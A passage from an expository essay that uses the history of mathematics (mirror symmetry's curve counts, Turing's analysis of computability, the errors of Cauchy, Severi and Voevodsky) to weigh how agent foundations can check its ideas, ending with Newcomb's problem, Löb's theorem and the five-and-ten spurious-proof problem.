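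The physicists considered the whole numbers better evidence than the two known values. David Morrison, who explained their calculation to other mathematicians, was more cautious. In *Mirror symmetry and rational curves on quintic threefolds*, he wrote that the arguments had "a rather numerological flavor". His caution was reasonable, because the divisions showed that the coefficients had some hidden structure, but not that they counted curves beyond degree 2.

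Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, were meanwhile calculating the degree-3 number with conventional methods and a computer program. They got 2,682,549,425, more than eight times the physicists' answer. Candelas recalls that algebraic geometers mostly sided with the Norwegians, whose method they understood in principle, while physicists favored the physicists' answer. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Explore Mirror Link Between Two Geometric Worlds* (2018) describes a hastily arranged meeting of the two groups in Berkeley in May 1991.

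Ellingsrud and Strømme then found an error in their program, corrected it, and also got 317,206,375. The mathematician Herb Clemens sent an email that, as Candelas remembers it, read "Physics wins". Candelas thinks the correction took a year, while the physicist Brian Greene, quoted in Manin's *Forgotten Motives* (2014), puts it at about a month. Morrison's guide mentions apparent "difficulties" with the degree-3 number, followed immediately by "Not any more!!"

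The more rigorous method had given the wrong answer, and its faulty program would have been easy to trust without another number to compare against. The two calculations had almost nothing in common, so they were very unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Both also produced exact numbers. If the physicists had predicted only that there were "many" cubic curves, either answer would have confirmed their prediction.

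The agreement impressed people who did not want to believe it. Candelas told SMRI that some mathematicians at the time would talk to a physicist only with the office door closed, because they feared hurting their chances of tenure. De la Ossa stressed that the physicists had predicted the number of curves of every degree, so mathematicians could keep testing the predictions.

Alexander Givental proved the physicists' statement about the quintic in 1996, according to *Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024). Mathematicians also had to work out what the physicists had been counting. Katz and Morrison (2022), in *Enumerative Geometry of the Mirror Quintic*, still put "counts" in quotation marks, because the numbers are now described as Gromov–Witten or Gopakumar–Vafa invariants, whose exact definitions settle, among other things, how to treat wrapped curves. Manin thought the episode reversed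 the usual relationship between the two subjects, in which mathematicians make physical intuition precise, because here physical intuition led mathematicians to structures they had not known about.

Examples confirmed mirror symmetry without explaining why it works. In 2018 the mathematician Mark Gross told Quanta Magazine that his field had about 400 million examples of mirror pairs, but that they gave little hint of the reason.

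### Turing's argument about a person with a pencil

Euler and Candelas could check their answers numerically. Alan Turing's problem in 1936 was to find the right definition of computability, and no calculation can show that an exact definition matches a vague idea.

The idea was a mechanical method, one that a person can follow with pencil and paper and no ingenuity, like long division. Logicians needed a definition because David Hilbert had famously asked for a method for deciding whether any given formula of a basic system of logic is provable. Someone who had such a method could simply show it, but proving that none exists requires knowing exactly what counts as a method.

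One early candidate for a definition of mechanical calculation was the class of primitive recursive functions, which logicians had studied since 1923. Roughly, these are the functions we can calculate with loops if we know before each loop starts how many times to repeat it. Multiplication repeats addition, powers repeat multiplication, and repeating each new operation gives one that grows faster. Applied to 3 and 3, the first four operations give 6, 9, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that moves up to a faster-growing operation whenever its input increases. It eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function, so the definition left it out, even though it was obviously mechanical, since a person with enough paper could calculate any of its values.

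Alonzo Church proposed another definition in Princeton in late 1933 or early 1934. He had invented a formal system that he hoped would be a foundation for all of mathematics. Two of his students showed that the system contradicted itself, but part of it, the lambda calculus, was consistent. It describes functions by repeated substitution. So many familiar functions could be described this way that Church suggested it covered everything a person could calculate mechanically.

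Kurt Gödel, who was visiting Princeton, called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory". According to Zach's *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*, Gödel then introduced a different class, the general recursive functions, though he did not at first claim that it captured mechanical calculation either. Stephen Kleene proved that the two classes were identical. Church took the agreement as evidence that both definitions were right and published his proposal. Gödel apparently remained unconvinced.

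Turing began by asking what a person can do while calculating a number, at a time when "computer" was still a job title. Epstein and Carnielli (1989) reprint his argument in *Turing and Post on Computability*, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. The person writes symbols on squared paper. A long strip of squares would do as well as a page, since arithmetic does not really need two dimensions.
2. There are only finitely many different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart.
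3. The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once. Turing's example is that nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.
4. The person can shift attention only a limited distance in one step.
5. Only finitely many states of mind matter, for the same reason that there are finitely many symbols.
6. The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine the next step, and each step changes at most one symbol.

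It is then easy to design a machine, called a Turing machine, that does the same work with an internal setting for each state of mind. For readers who were uneasy about "states of mind", Turing imagined a person who keeps stopping for a break and each time leaves a note explaining how to continue. If each note contains enough to carry out one step and write the next note, the note can replace the state of mind.

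Turing described the arguments for his definition of computability as appeals to intuition and "rather unsatisfactory mathematically". But they persuaded Gödel, who later called Turing's analysis correct "beyond any doubt". Church conceded that Turing's definition, unlike his own, made the match with the ordinary idea of computation immediately evident. Exact definitions also allowed Church and Turing to prove that the decision method Hilbert sought does not exist.

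Turing proved in an appendix that his machines calculate exactly the functions that Church's system defines. So Gödel had rejected one exact definition and accepted another that covers the same functions. Church had avoided a definition error, but he had given Gödel too little reason to believe so. Only an informal argument could supply that reason, because the definition had to match an informal idea.

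Turing's definition also had independent support. He showed that his machines could calculate π, *e* and large classes of other numbers that people naturally regard as calculable. Emil Post, working separately in New York, arrived at almost the same model, in which a worker moves along a row of boxes and marks or erases them. Every serious attempt to define mechanical calculation since then has produced the same class of functions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), and nobody has found a counterexample like Ackermann's.

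The agreement alone would be weaker evidence than it seems because, as the logician Georg Kreisel objected in 1965, a systematic error could affect all the definitions in the same way. Post wanted people to treat the claim as a hypothesis, and complained that calling it a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification". Several logicians have derived the claim from axioms about calculation, but a proof can't remove the need for verification, because someone has to judge whether its axioms are right.

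### Which of these checks agent foundations has

Agent foundations researchers have no numerical check like Euler's 1.644934. The closest they have is a puzzle with an obvious answer, such as a choice between $5 and $10. A theory that leads an agent to take the $5 is wrong, and researchers do reject theories for failures like this. But getting the obvious answer is a much weaker test than matching a number to six decimal places, because many bad theories will also pass it.

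Experiments tested Dirac's work, but they can't yet test most research on agency because its theories make few predictions about existing systems. The field also mostly lacks the kind of check that resolved the mirror symmetry dispute. That check required two unrelated methods that could each answer the same question exactly, and most questions about agents have no such method.

Several sets of axioms for rational preference lead to expected utility, which resembles the agreement between Church, Turing and Post on computability. Kreisel's objection that agreeing definitions may share an error is stronger here, because the standard theorems all assume that preferences are complete. They could therefore all be wrong about agents with preferential gaps.

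Turing's case is the closest one, since agent foundations needs definitions more than anything else. Altair, who doubted that experiments had helped Turing, could add that Turing's main argument uses only facts about people that any reader can confirm. But Turing was describing a routine job that thousands of people did every day, and everyone agreed that long division was mechanical and that inventing a new theorem was not. There is no similar agreement about whether a thermostat, a company or a chatbot is an agent.

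Computation may therefore have been unusually easy to formalize, and a remark by Gödel supports that view. In a 1946 lecture quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that Turing's concept was the first interesting one of its kind to have an absolute definition, meaning one that doesn't depend on the choice of formal system. Logicians had been able to define "provable" and "definable" only relative to a particular language. If two ideas so close to computation lacked absolute definitions, it would be optimistic to expect one for "agent".

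Turing also left out time. He asked what a person could calculate eventually, and the details of the machine don't change the answer, but they do change how long a calculation takes. Checking whether a word of *n* letters reads the same backward takes a number of steps proportional to *n*² on a Turing machine with one tape, but only to *n* on a machine with two. Embedded agents have limited time and memory, so a theory of them can't ignore such differences, and formal definitions of embedded agency are less likely to agree than those of computability were.

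On the other hand, computation did not look easy to define before 1936. Primitive recursion had failed to capture all computable functions, Church's first system was contradictory, and Hilbert and Ackermann had expected to find the decision method for logic that Turing and Church proved impossible. Gödel said that logicians had not perceived the concept sharply until Turing showed them how. Someone in 1930 could reasonably have argued that "mechanical" was too vague to define.

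The objection is probably right that agency is harder, mainly because of the disputed examples and the limits on time, but it is weaker as a reason to give up on Turing's approach. Turing analyzed one narrow activity rather than trying to define thinking, or even mathematics. He broke that activity into assumptions so plain that a critic could reject a particular one, as Gödel did many years later when he questioned whether a developing mind has only finitely many states. A researcher who wants to define agency could begin with something equally narrow, such as how a person with limited time should bet on the outcome of a long calculation.

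## Mathematics in which informal reasoning hid errors

Euler, Dirac and the string theorists all had some way to detect their errors. Other mathematicians trusted arguments when they had no such check or didn't use the one they had, and some of their errors survived for decades. Augustin-Louis Cauchy, the Italian geometers of the early twentieth century and the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky all published claims that turned out to be false, although they had very different ideas of what a proof should look like.

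### Cauchy's theorem about infinite sums

Cauchy's false theorem appears in an 1821 textbook that he wrote to make calculus rigorous. It concerns continuous functions, roughly those whose graphs have no jumps. The sum of any finite number of continuous functions is continuous. Cauchy claimed that the same is true of infinitely many, provided that the sum converges, meaning that the running totals approach a definite value.

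In 1826 Niels Henrik Abel, then 23, remarked in a footnote that the theorem "suffers exceptions". His example was

sin *x* − ½ sin 2*x* + ⅓ sin 3*x* − ¼ sin 4*x* + …

Every term is a smooth wave. From 0 up to but not including π, the sum equals *x*/2, so the graph is a straight line that climbs toward π/2, or about 1.57. At *x* = π the sum drops to 0, because the sine of any whole multiple of π is zero and so every term is zero.

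Cauchy's proof splits the sum *s*(*x*) into its first *n* terms, *s*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*), and a remainder, *r*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*). If we move a short distance *h*, the sum changes by at most

|*s*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x* + *h*) − *s*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*)| + |*r*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x* + *h*)| + |*r*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*)|.

The first part is small because a finite sum of continuous functions is continuous. The other two are small if *n* is large, so the whole change is small and there can be no jump.

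But how large *n* must be depends on *x*. In Abel's example, the remainder after 100 terms is about 0.62 at *x* = π − 0.01. After 1,000 terms it is less than 0.1 at that point, but about 0.62 at π − 0.001. However many terms we take, there is a point still closer to π where the remainder is large.

The repair is to require that one *n* work for every *x*. Ordinary convergence means that for every *x* and every ε > 0 there is an *N* such that |*r*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*)| < ε whenever *n* ≥ *N*. Uniform convergence means that for every ε > 0 there is an *N* such that |*r*<sub>*n*</sub>(*x*)| < ε for every *x* whenever *n* ≥ *N*. The definitions differ only in whether *N* may depend on *x*, and Cauchy's proof works with the second. Philipp Seidel and George Stokes each published a version of the condition in the late 1840s, and it became a basic tool of analysis.

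The philosopher Imre Lakatos asked why mathematicians took a quarter of a century to find the error in Cauchy's proof that a convergent series of continuous functions has a continuous sum. In an appendix to his book *Proofs and Refutations*, he pointed out that counterexamples were older than the theorem, since Joseph Fourier, in his work on heat, had already added up waves to get functions with jumps. Lakatos thought mathematicians had treated such examples as exceptions to avoid. Abel, for instance, retreated to power series, where the conclusion holds, and did not ask which step of the proof had failed. Seidel reasoned that if the theorem was false, its proof must contain a hidden assumption, and he went through it line by line until he found the one now called uniform convergence.

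This case supports both sides of the argument about rigor. Cauchy's proof was wrong, but Seidel could derive a new concept from it only because Cauchy had written out enough of the proof to examine.

Lakatos later changed his mind about whether Cauchy had made a mistake. Cauchy reasoned with infinitesimals, and after Abraham Robinson made these rigorous, Lakatos argued that the theorem was true in Cauchy's own terms. Much of the dispute is about what Cauchy did after publishing the theorem. According to *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021), he was silent on the subject for several decades and then, in 1853, restated the theorem without mentioning Abel. He now required the remainder to become infinitely small "always", and he considered a series that is essentially Abel's with the jump moved to 0. *Cauchy's continuum* (2011) argues that the meaning of "always" becomes clear only when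 Cauchy tests this series at *x* = 1/*n*. If *n* is infinitely large, 1/*n* is infinitely close to the jump, and the remainder there is still about 0.62, so the series fails the condition and is no longer a counterexample.

*Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms* (2017) describes a long-standing debate over whether Cauchy changed his sum theorem in 1853 or only explained it. Many historians say that he added uniform convergence. *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking* (2012) argues against this because the modern definition needs two variables and Cauchy used only one, which ranged over a line that included infinitesimals. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) reports that Robinson thought the 1821 version was incorrect as stated because it required convergence only at ordinary points.

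In 1821 Cauchy did not define exactly what convergence near a point required, so his readers did not know which theorem he was claiming. He may have had the stronger condition in mind all along, as Lakatos later read him, but Abel could not tell, and specialists still disagree two centuries later.

### What the Italian geometers achieved

An algebraic surface is a surface defined by polynomial equations, such as the sphere *x*² + *y*² + *z*² = 1, though geometers usually let the coordinates be complex numbers. By the late nineteenth century mathematicians had a good theory of algebraic curves, but surfaces still seemed chaotic. Within a few decades Guido Castelnuovo and Federigo Enriques had sorted them into families. Their classification was a major achievement of twentieth-century mathematics, but their proofs were not rigorous enough for a journal to accept today.

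De Toffoli and Fontanari (2022), in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*, describe how Castelnuovo and Enriques worked. Castelnuovo recalled that they built many examples in their heads and sorted them into two imaginary display cases, one for surfaces that behaved much as curves do and the other for surfaces that produced exceptions of every kind. They guessed at properties that both sorts should share, built new examples to test the guesses, and looked for a proof only when a guess had survived.

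In 1889 Castelnuovo solved a hard counting problem by assuming, without proof, that the number of solutions stays the same when a curve breaks up into simpler pieces. He told his readers that he was relying more on intuition and various checks than on real mathematical reasoning, and said it was good for science to state what one assumes and what one proves. Jaffe and Quinn recommended nearly the same practice a century later. Felix Klein justified Castelnuovo's assumption with topology in 1892, and Francesco Severi did so with algebra in 1921.

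Fabio Conforto, a student of Enriques, recalled telling Enriques on a walk that he couldn't see why a certain statement was true. They had already tried and failed to prove it. Enriques stopped, pointed his stick at a little dog on a windowsill, and said that Conforto might as well claim not to see the dog. They put the statement in their book, and years later Conforto thought that it perhaps still lacked a satisfactory proof.

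Enriques worked informally partly on principle. He distinguished small-scale logic, which examines each step of an argument, from large-scale logic, which examines how the parts of a theory fit together, and he complained that teachers cared too much about the first. He had a point, since an expert who knows how a result should fit with everything around it can often spot a false claim faster than someone who checks each line. But Conforto could not see what Enriques saw. De Toffoli and Fontanari think the lack of checkable steps explains both why errors in the school's publications often went unnoticed and why the school ended when it did.

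### Mumford's defense of Enriques

One of the school's central theorems gives the number of independent ways to move a curve on a surface, apart from the most obvious kind of movement. Enriques published a proof in 1904 and later wrote that everyone had at first accepted it. He had counted the curve's infinitesimal movements and assumed without proof that each was the beginning of an actual movement.

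Ignoring negligible terms can make an impossible movement seem possible, as Enriques explained in 1936 with surfaces that touch along a line. Suppose a cylinder lies on a table. If we move a point sideways off the line of contact by a tiny distance ε, the table is still at height 0 and the cylinder is at a height proportional to ε². If we ignore ε², the point still seems to lie on both surfaces, but in fact no point off the line does. Ignoring such a term is harmless when Leibniz works out the slope of *x*², but here it leads to a false conclusion.

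The theorem was still true. Henri Poincaré proved it in 1910 using methods from analysis, which the Italians found alien. Enriques kept looking for a geometric proof, and in 1936 he published one that he called fully rigorous. Castelnuovo, who edited Enriques's last book after his death, wrote that the argument had many gaps but contained ideas that might be worth completing.

David Mumford, one of the geometers who rebuilt the subject, had assumed that the Italians were hopelessly stuck on this problem. He changed his mind when two historians pointed him to Enriques's papers from the 1930s. In *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*, Mumford (2011) credits Enriques with a nearly complete geometric proof, and with seeing the key idea before Alexander Grothendieck, whose methods eventually solved the problem. According to Mumford, Enriques had the right ideas about infinitely close curves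 but did not know how to define them, and he was about as rigorous as Leibniz.

The comparison with Leibniz is generous but fair, and it makes the Italian school harder to use as a cautionary tale. Enriques's intuition was mostly reliable, but he didn't know which arguments about his undefined objects were permissible. Mumford says Enriques realized this himself. Nobody else could work out which arguments were permissible from what he wrote.

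### Severi's assumption

Severi, the youngest of the three leaders, had the same habits but worse results. He was also powerful, and it must have been hard for a young Italian geometer to tell him that a proof was missing. *Francesco Severi* (2018) includes a letter in which he scolds the younger geometer Beniamino Segre over a draft about Italian geometry, complaining that Segre has overrated Castelnuovo and Enriques and underrated Severi himself. He adds that Segre does not yet understand algebraic geometry deeply enough to judge it reliably. After Severi's death, Segre called him a giant of modern mathematical thought.

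From the early 1930s, Severi wrote a long series of papers on sets of points on a surface. Roughly speaking, he called two sets equivalent if one can turn into the other through a family described by rational functions of a single variable, possibly after adding the same extra points to both. On a curve, a fixed number of parameters determines a set's class, however many points the set has. Severi took it as almost evident that something similar holds on surfaces.

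Mumford (1969), in *Rational equivalence of 0-cycles on surfaces*, a ten-page paper that he had submitted in November 1968, proved that it does not. A set of *m* points on a surface has 2*m* degrees of freedom, two for each point. If *c* parameters were enough to label the classes, every set would belong to a family of equivalent sets with at least 2*m* − *c* degrees of freedom. Mumford considered surfaces that have a regular 2-form, which is a way of assigning signed areas that never becomes infinite. Adding up the form over the *m* points gives a similar form on the space of all such sets, and this has to vanish along any family of equivalent sets. By a standard fact of linear algebra, it can vanish on at most half of the 2*m* dimensions. So around a typical set the family has at most *m* degrees of freedom, and

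2*m* − *c* ≤ *m*, which means *m* ≤ *c*.

This is false as soon as we choose more than *c* points. No fixed number of parameters is enough.

Mumford took the main step, that the form vanishes along such families, from Severi, who had developed it but never used it to refute his own assumption. Mumford concluded that the Italians' technique had served them better here than their "vaunted intuition", the reverse of the school's usual reputation.

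He also complained that it was hard to find a precise definition of equivalence anywhere in Severi's papers. Mathematicians were still arguing about the definition at their international congress in 1954. His other complaint was that it was often hard to tell which of Severi's results depended on the false assumption. In one 1934 paper, Severi did write "let us assume" before a statement of this kind. Where he left that out, a reader who wanted to use one of his theorems first had to reconstruct the entire argument.

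Rebuilding the subject took about thirty years. Oscar Zariski and André Weil began to supply new algebraic foundations, and Jean-Pierre Serre and Grothendieck then replaced much of their work. Jaffe and Quinn note that suspicion of the field was so strong in 1946 that Weil felt he had to defend his interest in it. In the 1960s Kunihiko Kodaira, and separately a group around Igor Shafarevich in Moscow, proved the classification of surfaces again by modern methods and found that it had been essentially right. Many of the school's theorems were true, so a large part of the harm from its informal reasoning was the work needed to identify them.

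### Voevodsky's two mistakes

Cauchy wrote before mathematicians had agreed on what convergence meant, and Enriques thought detailed proofs were for people who couldn't see the truth without them. Voevodsky wrote conventional modern proofs and won the Fields Medal in 2002, yet he published two serious errors that his colleagues failed to catch for years.

The first error was in a 1991 paper by Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky about an idea of Grothendieck's. Topologists want to describe a shape in a way that ignores stretching and squashing. Grothendieck suggested recording its points, the paths between points, the ways to slide one path into another, the ways to deform one slide into another, and so on without end, which gives a structure called an ∞-groupoid. The rules for combining these can hold exactly, or they can hold only up to some further deformation, which makes them much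 harder to work with. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed to have proved that exact rules are enough to describe every shape.

In October 1998 Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, argued that exact rules cannot even describe an ordinary sphere. The heart of the matter is a short calculation. Take two slides, *a* and *b*, that each begin and end with the path that stays put. We can perform them side by side, written *a* · *b*, or one after the other, written *a* ∘ *b*. If the rules are exact, then

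(*a* · *b*) ∘ (*c* · *d*) = (*a* ∘ *c*) · (*b* ∘ *d*).

Let *e* be the slide that does nothing. Then

*a* ∘ *b* = (*a* · *e*) ∘ (*e* · *b*) = (*a* ∘ *e*) · (*e* ∘ *b*) = *a* · *b*,

*a* ∘ *b* = (*e* · *a*) ∘ (*b* · *e*) = (*e* ∘ *b*) · (*a* ∘ *e*) = *b* · *a*.

So in an ∞-groupoid with exact rules, *a* · *b* and *b* · *a* are exactly the same thing. In a real space they differ, and we get from one to the other by moving *a* and *b* around each other. If we keep going until both are back where they started, we have made a full turn. On a sphere there are turns of this kind that no deformation can undo, and an ∞-groupoid with exact rules cannot represent them.

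Simpson wrote that the phenomenon was well known, but earlier results of this kind had assumed either a narrower definition than Kapranov and Voevodsky's or a different method of turning the algebra back into a shape. Simpson's argument covered every reasonable method, including theirs. But he could not say where their proof went wrong. Their proof left out many details, including one proof "left to the reader", and he could only suggest that it was unclear about the slides that do nothing.

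Mathematicians now had a published theorem and an apparent proof that it was false. *Weak identity arrows in higher categories*, from 2005, reports the conclusion that one of the two papers must contain an error. Voevodsky was sure that the error wasn't in his paper. He and Kapranov had considered a similar objection and had persuaded each other that it did not apply. He changed his mind only in the fall of 2013.

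In an essay that the Institute for Advanced Study published the following year, he called the situation outrageous and gave two reasons for it. Nobody could point to the mistake in the proof, so Simpson might have been the one who was wrong. He and Kapranov also had strong reputations by then, so no one challenged them, though other researchers quietly stopped using the theorem. In Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* (2015), he said more bluntly that the theorem was "plainly wrong" because he and Kapranov had proved it in all the difficult cases and never bothered to check the simple one.

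*Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) says that most people seemed to accept Simpson's paper, but that it was still unclear where the mistake in Kapranov and Voevodsky's proof was. Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, traced it to a single sentence in the proof of a lemma. The sentence begins with "Therefore there exists" and asserts something for which he gives a counterexample. He also proved a version of the first half of their paper, so some of it was sound. At least one mathematics institute's web page, *Homotopy type theory*, credits Kapranov and Voevodsky with proving the conjecture.

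As with Cauchy, the failure raised a good question about how many of the rules can be exact, if not all of them can. According to *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* (2025), relaxing just the rule that starts the calculation above is enough for shapes that need only three levels of description. Simpson had conjectured that one could instead keep that rule and relax only the requirement that doing nothing changes nothing.

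Voevodsky's second mistake, which worried him more, was in a paper of 1992–93 that became part of the foundation of a new field, motivic cohomology. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work, but none of them noticed the mistake. Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma was false only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for every application, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

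He didn't think this was bad luck, because a technical argument that resembles correct ones and comes from "a trusted author" is, he wrote, hardly ever checked in detail. He had seen others make mistakes too. Soon after Spencer Bloch published an important paper in the same field in 1986, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in its first lemma, and the eventual repair replaced one paragraph with thirty pages.

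By his own account, Voevodsky began looking for a practical proof assistant around 2000, before the 2013 discovery that people sometimes say drove him to computers. A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof as the mathematician writes it. He found none that suited his kind of mathematics, so he spent years developing a new formal language for it. The error he accepted in 2013 was "just like a little present", he told Nautilus, because it strengthened a case he was already making.

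Voevodsky said he wanted machines to check his proofs so that he could return to more adventurous research. He had been working on a theory much more complicated than the ones in which he had made mistakes, and he saw no way to be sure it was correct. He estimated that mathematics was 5% insight and 95% checking one's own work, and he largely gave up curiosity-driven research because it needed more checking than he could do. His argument for rigor is unusual, since people normally complain that rigor slows down the imagination.

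### What hid the errors and what exposed them

| Claim | Appeared | Shown to be false | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy's theorem on sums | 1821 | 1826 | 1847 |
| Severi's assumption | 1934 or earlier | 1968 | None to find, as he gave no proof |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem | 1991 | 1998 | 2020 |
| Voevodsky's lemma | 1993 | 1999–2000 | 1999–2000 |

These are only the errors that somebody found, so the dates may well understate how long errors usually last. The dates still suggest that it is much easier to learn that a theorem is false than to learn why.

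Missing definitions largely explain Cauchy's and Severi's errors but explain very little about Voevodsky's. Kapranov and Voevodsky defined their ∞-groupoids exactly and still reached a false result. That exactness let Simpson refute the result by reasoning about their definition, without finding their mistake. Nobody could refute Severi this way until others, especially Claude Chevalley, had defined equivalence precisely. Much of agent foundations also lacks precise definitions, and a critic who supplies them may be told that they were not the ones intended.

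Authority mattered in all three cases, but rarely as crudely as in Severi's letter. Voevodsky's readers trusted his lemma without being afraid of him, since they had no reason to spend weeks on something a careful person had presumably checked. Readers can also come to trust a statement that its author never claimed to have proved. Urs (2021), a commenter on a mathematics forum, pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten once described a claim in string theory as an "obvious guess", and that the next author to use it cited it as an established fact. The guess is probably right, but anyone who read only the citation could not have known it was a guess.

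More examples would have helped Cauchy, since Fourier's sums were already available, and Kapranov and Voevodsky, since the sphere is about the first shape anyone would try. It is less clear that they would have helped Severi. His assumption fails on some ordinary surfaces, but showing this for any one of them requires an argument like Mumford's. Castelnuovo's display cases worked because he could tell whether a given surface had the property that interested him. Most theories of agency imply too little about existing systems for anyone to test them this way.

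In these cases, building on a result was a poor way to expose its errors. Cauchy used his theorem to prove the binomial series, which was correct, so the result did not reveal the theorem's error. Voevodsky's false lemma supported a whole field for years without causing trouble, because a weaker, true statement would have been enough in every application. The doubtful theorem of 1991 lasted partly because nobody needed it, and researchers who avoided it lost nothing by leaving the question open. Even heavy use tests only the part of a claim that people rely on, and the errors in Severi's papers did the most damage because nobody could tell which part that was.

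In each case, someone exposed the error by setting out to check the work. Abel worked through an example, Simpson and Mumford proved the opposite of what had been claimed, and Deligne read every line. A proof assistant also checks every line, and it would have rejected both of Voevodsky's faulty proofs. It would also have forced Cauchy to choose between two kinds of convergence. It could not have helped Enriques in 1936, because he would first have had to enter a definition of an infinitely close curve, which he did not have.

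## Decision theory: what formal models showed and what remains undefined

Decision theorists who study agency also have an undefined notion, and many of them met it through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes and may take both or only Box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in Box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

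Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. An agent that takes only B can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and one that takes both boxes can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the agent takes only B. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, so the agent takes both and usually leaves with $1,000.

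That makes the evidential theory look better, but it has a problem case too. In a hypothetical world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Taking up smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, so under the simplest version of the theory the agent refrains, even though refraining does nothing to prevent cancer.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) aims for an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. The informal idea starts with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. A good predictor is like the second calculator, because she works out what the agent is about to work out. The agent should therefore choose as if it were setting its algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs. It can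 ignore the lesion, because the lesion doesn't run the algorithm.

Versions of this idea circulated for years before that paper. Some attempts to make it precise succeeded, and others failed because they required a notion that nobody has defined.

### The agent that takes $5

One direct way to formalize the idea is to give a program its own source code and the source code of its world, and let it search for proofs about what follows from each possible output. Demski and Garrabrant show what can go wrong when such a program chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill.

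1. Spend some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*", with *x* greater than *y*.
2. If the search finds one, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

The program receives whichever bill it takes. If it searches long enough for the proof, it takes the $5, even though it seems that no such proof could exist and that the program would take the $10.

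The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. We might expect a good formal system to be able to prove, for any statement *P*, that if *P* is provable then *P* is true. Löb showed that a system can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway. In symbols, with □*P* for "*P* is provable",

if □*P* → *P* is provable, then *P* is provable.

The proof assumes that the system can prove □*P* → *P*, and uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself and amounts to "if *S* is provable, then *P*". If *S* is provable, the system can also prove that *S* is provable, and by combining the two it can prove *P*. So *P* is provable, and by the assumption *P* is true. This shows that if *S* is provable, then *P*, which is *S* itself. We have therefore proved *S*, so *S* is provable and *P* follows.

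Let *P* be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Suppose *P* is provable. Then the search will find a suitable proof, and the program will take the $5. The first half of *P* is true because taking the $5 does yield $5. The second half is also true, because the program does not take the $10, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The system can carry out this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*. The program therefore finds a suitable proof and takes the $5.

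Every step in this proof is valid and its conclusion is true, although Demski and Garrabrant call it spurious. The designer misinterpreted "if I take the $10, I get $0" as a statement of what the program *would* get if it took the $10. Giving the program more computing time does not correct that error.

People suspected this problem before anyone worked it out. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, cousin_it (2012), the screen name of Vladimir Slepnev, credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out the danger and two other people with asking for a formal version. His example has an agent that checks any proof it receives and acts on it if the proof is valid. The proof comes from a separate program that searches only for a proof favoring the worse action. By Löb's theorem the search succeeds, and the agent takes the worse action. An adviser who offers only valid proofs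 can therefore get this agent to take any available action.

The discussion under the post shows how exact definitions help. One reader wondered whether a spurious proof could also come up first in an ordinary search that tries short proofs before long ones. Another, gRR, posted several programs and argued that they had this property, and cousin_it kept finding gaps in the arguments, such as a step that assumed the proof system was consistent. They could settle each point in a few lines because they could inspect the programs. But cousin_it also told gRR that the attempt lacked "a compelling internal idea" and that rearranging symbols would probably just introduce subtler mistakes.

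### Repairs

Searching for short proofs first seems to help, since the genuine proof that $10 is better is very short. cousin_it noted that this depends on the world being simple. If the world performs a long calculation before paying the $10, the genuine proof has to follow that calculation, while the spurious one can skip it and remain short.

A better repair is the "chicken rule". The program first looks for a proof that it will not take a certain bill, and if it finds one, it takes that bill. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes such an agent as willing to defy a proof about its own action. The rule blocks the argument above at the step which concludes that the program takes the $5 and therefore not the $10. To draw that conclusion, the proof system would have to prove that the chicken rule never applies, and so that the system never proves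 a falsehood about the program. That amounts to proving its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't do that.

The chicken rule fixes the five-and-ten problem, but it does not define what an action would lead to. Scott Garrabrant had informally conjectured that proof length could be used to distinguish real counterfactual consequences from spurious ones. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent with two actions. Action 2 pays $5. Action 1 pays $10 if the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and $0 if they aren't. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove from those axioms that action 1 pays $10.

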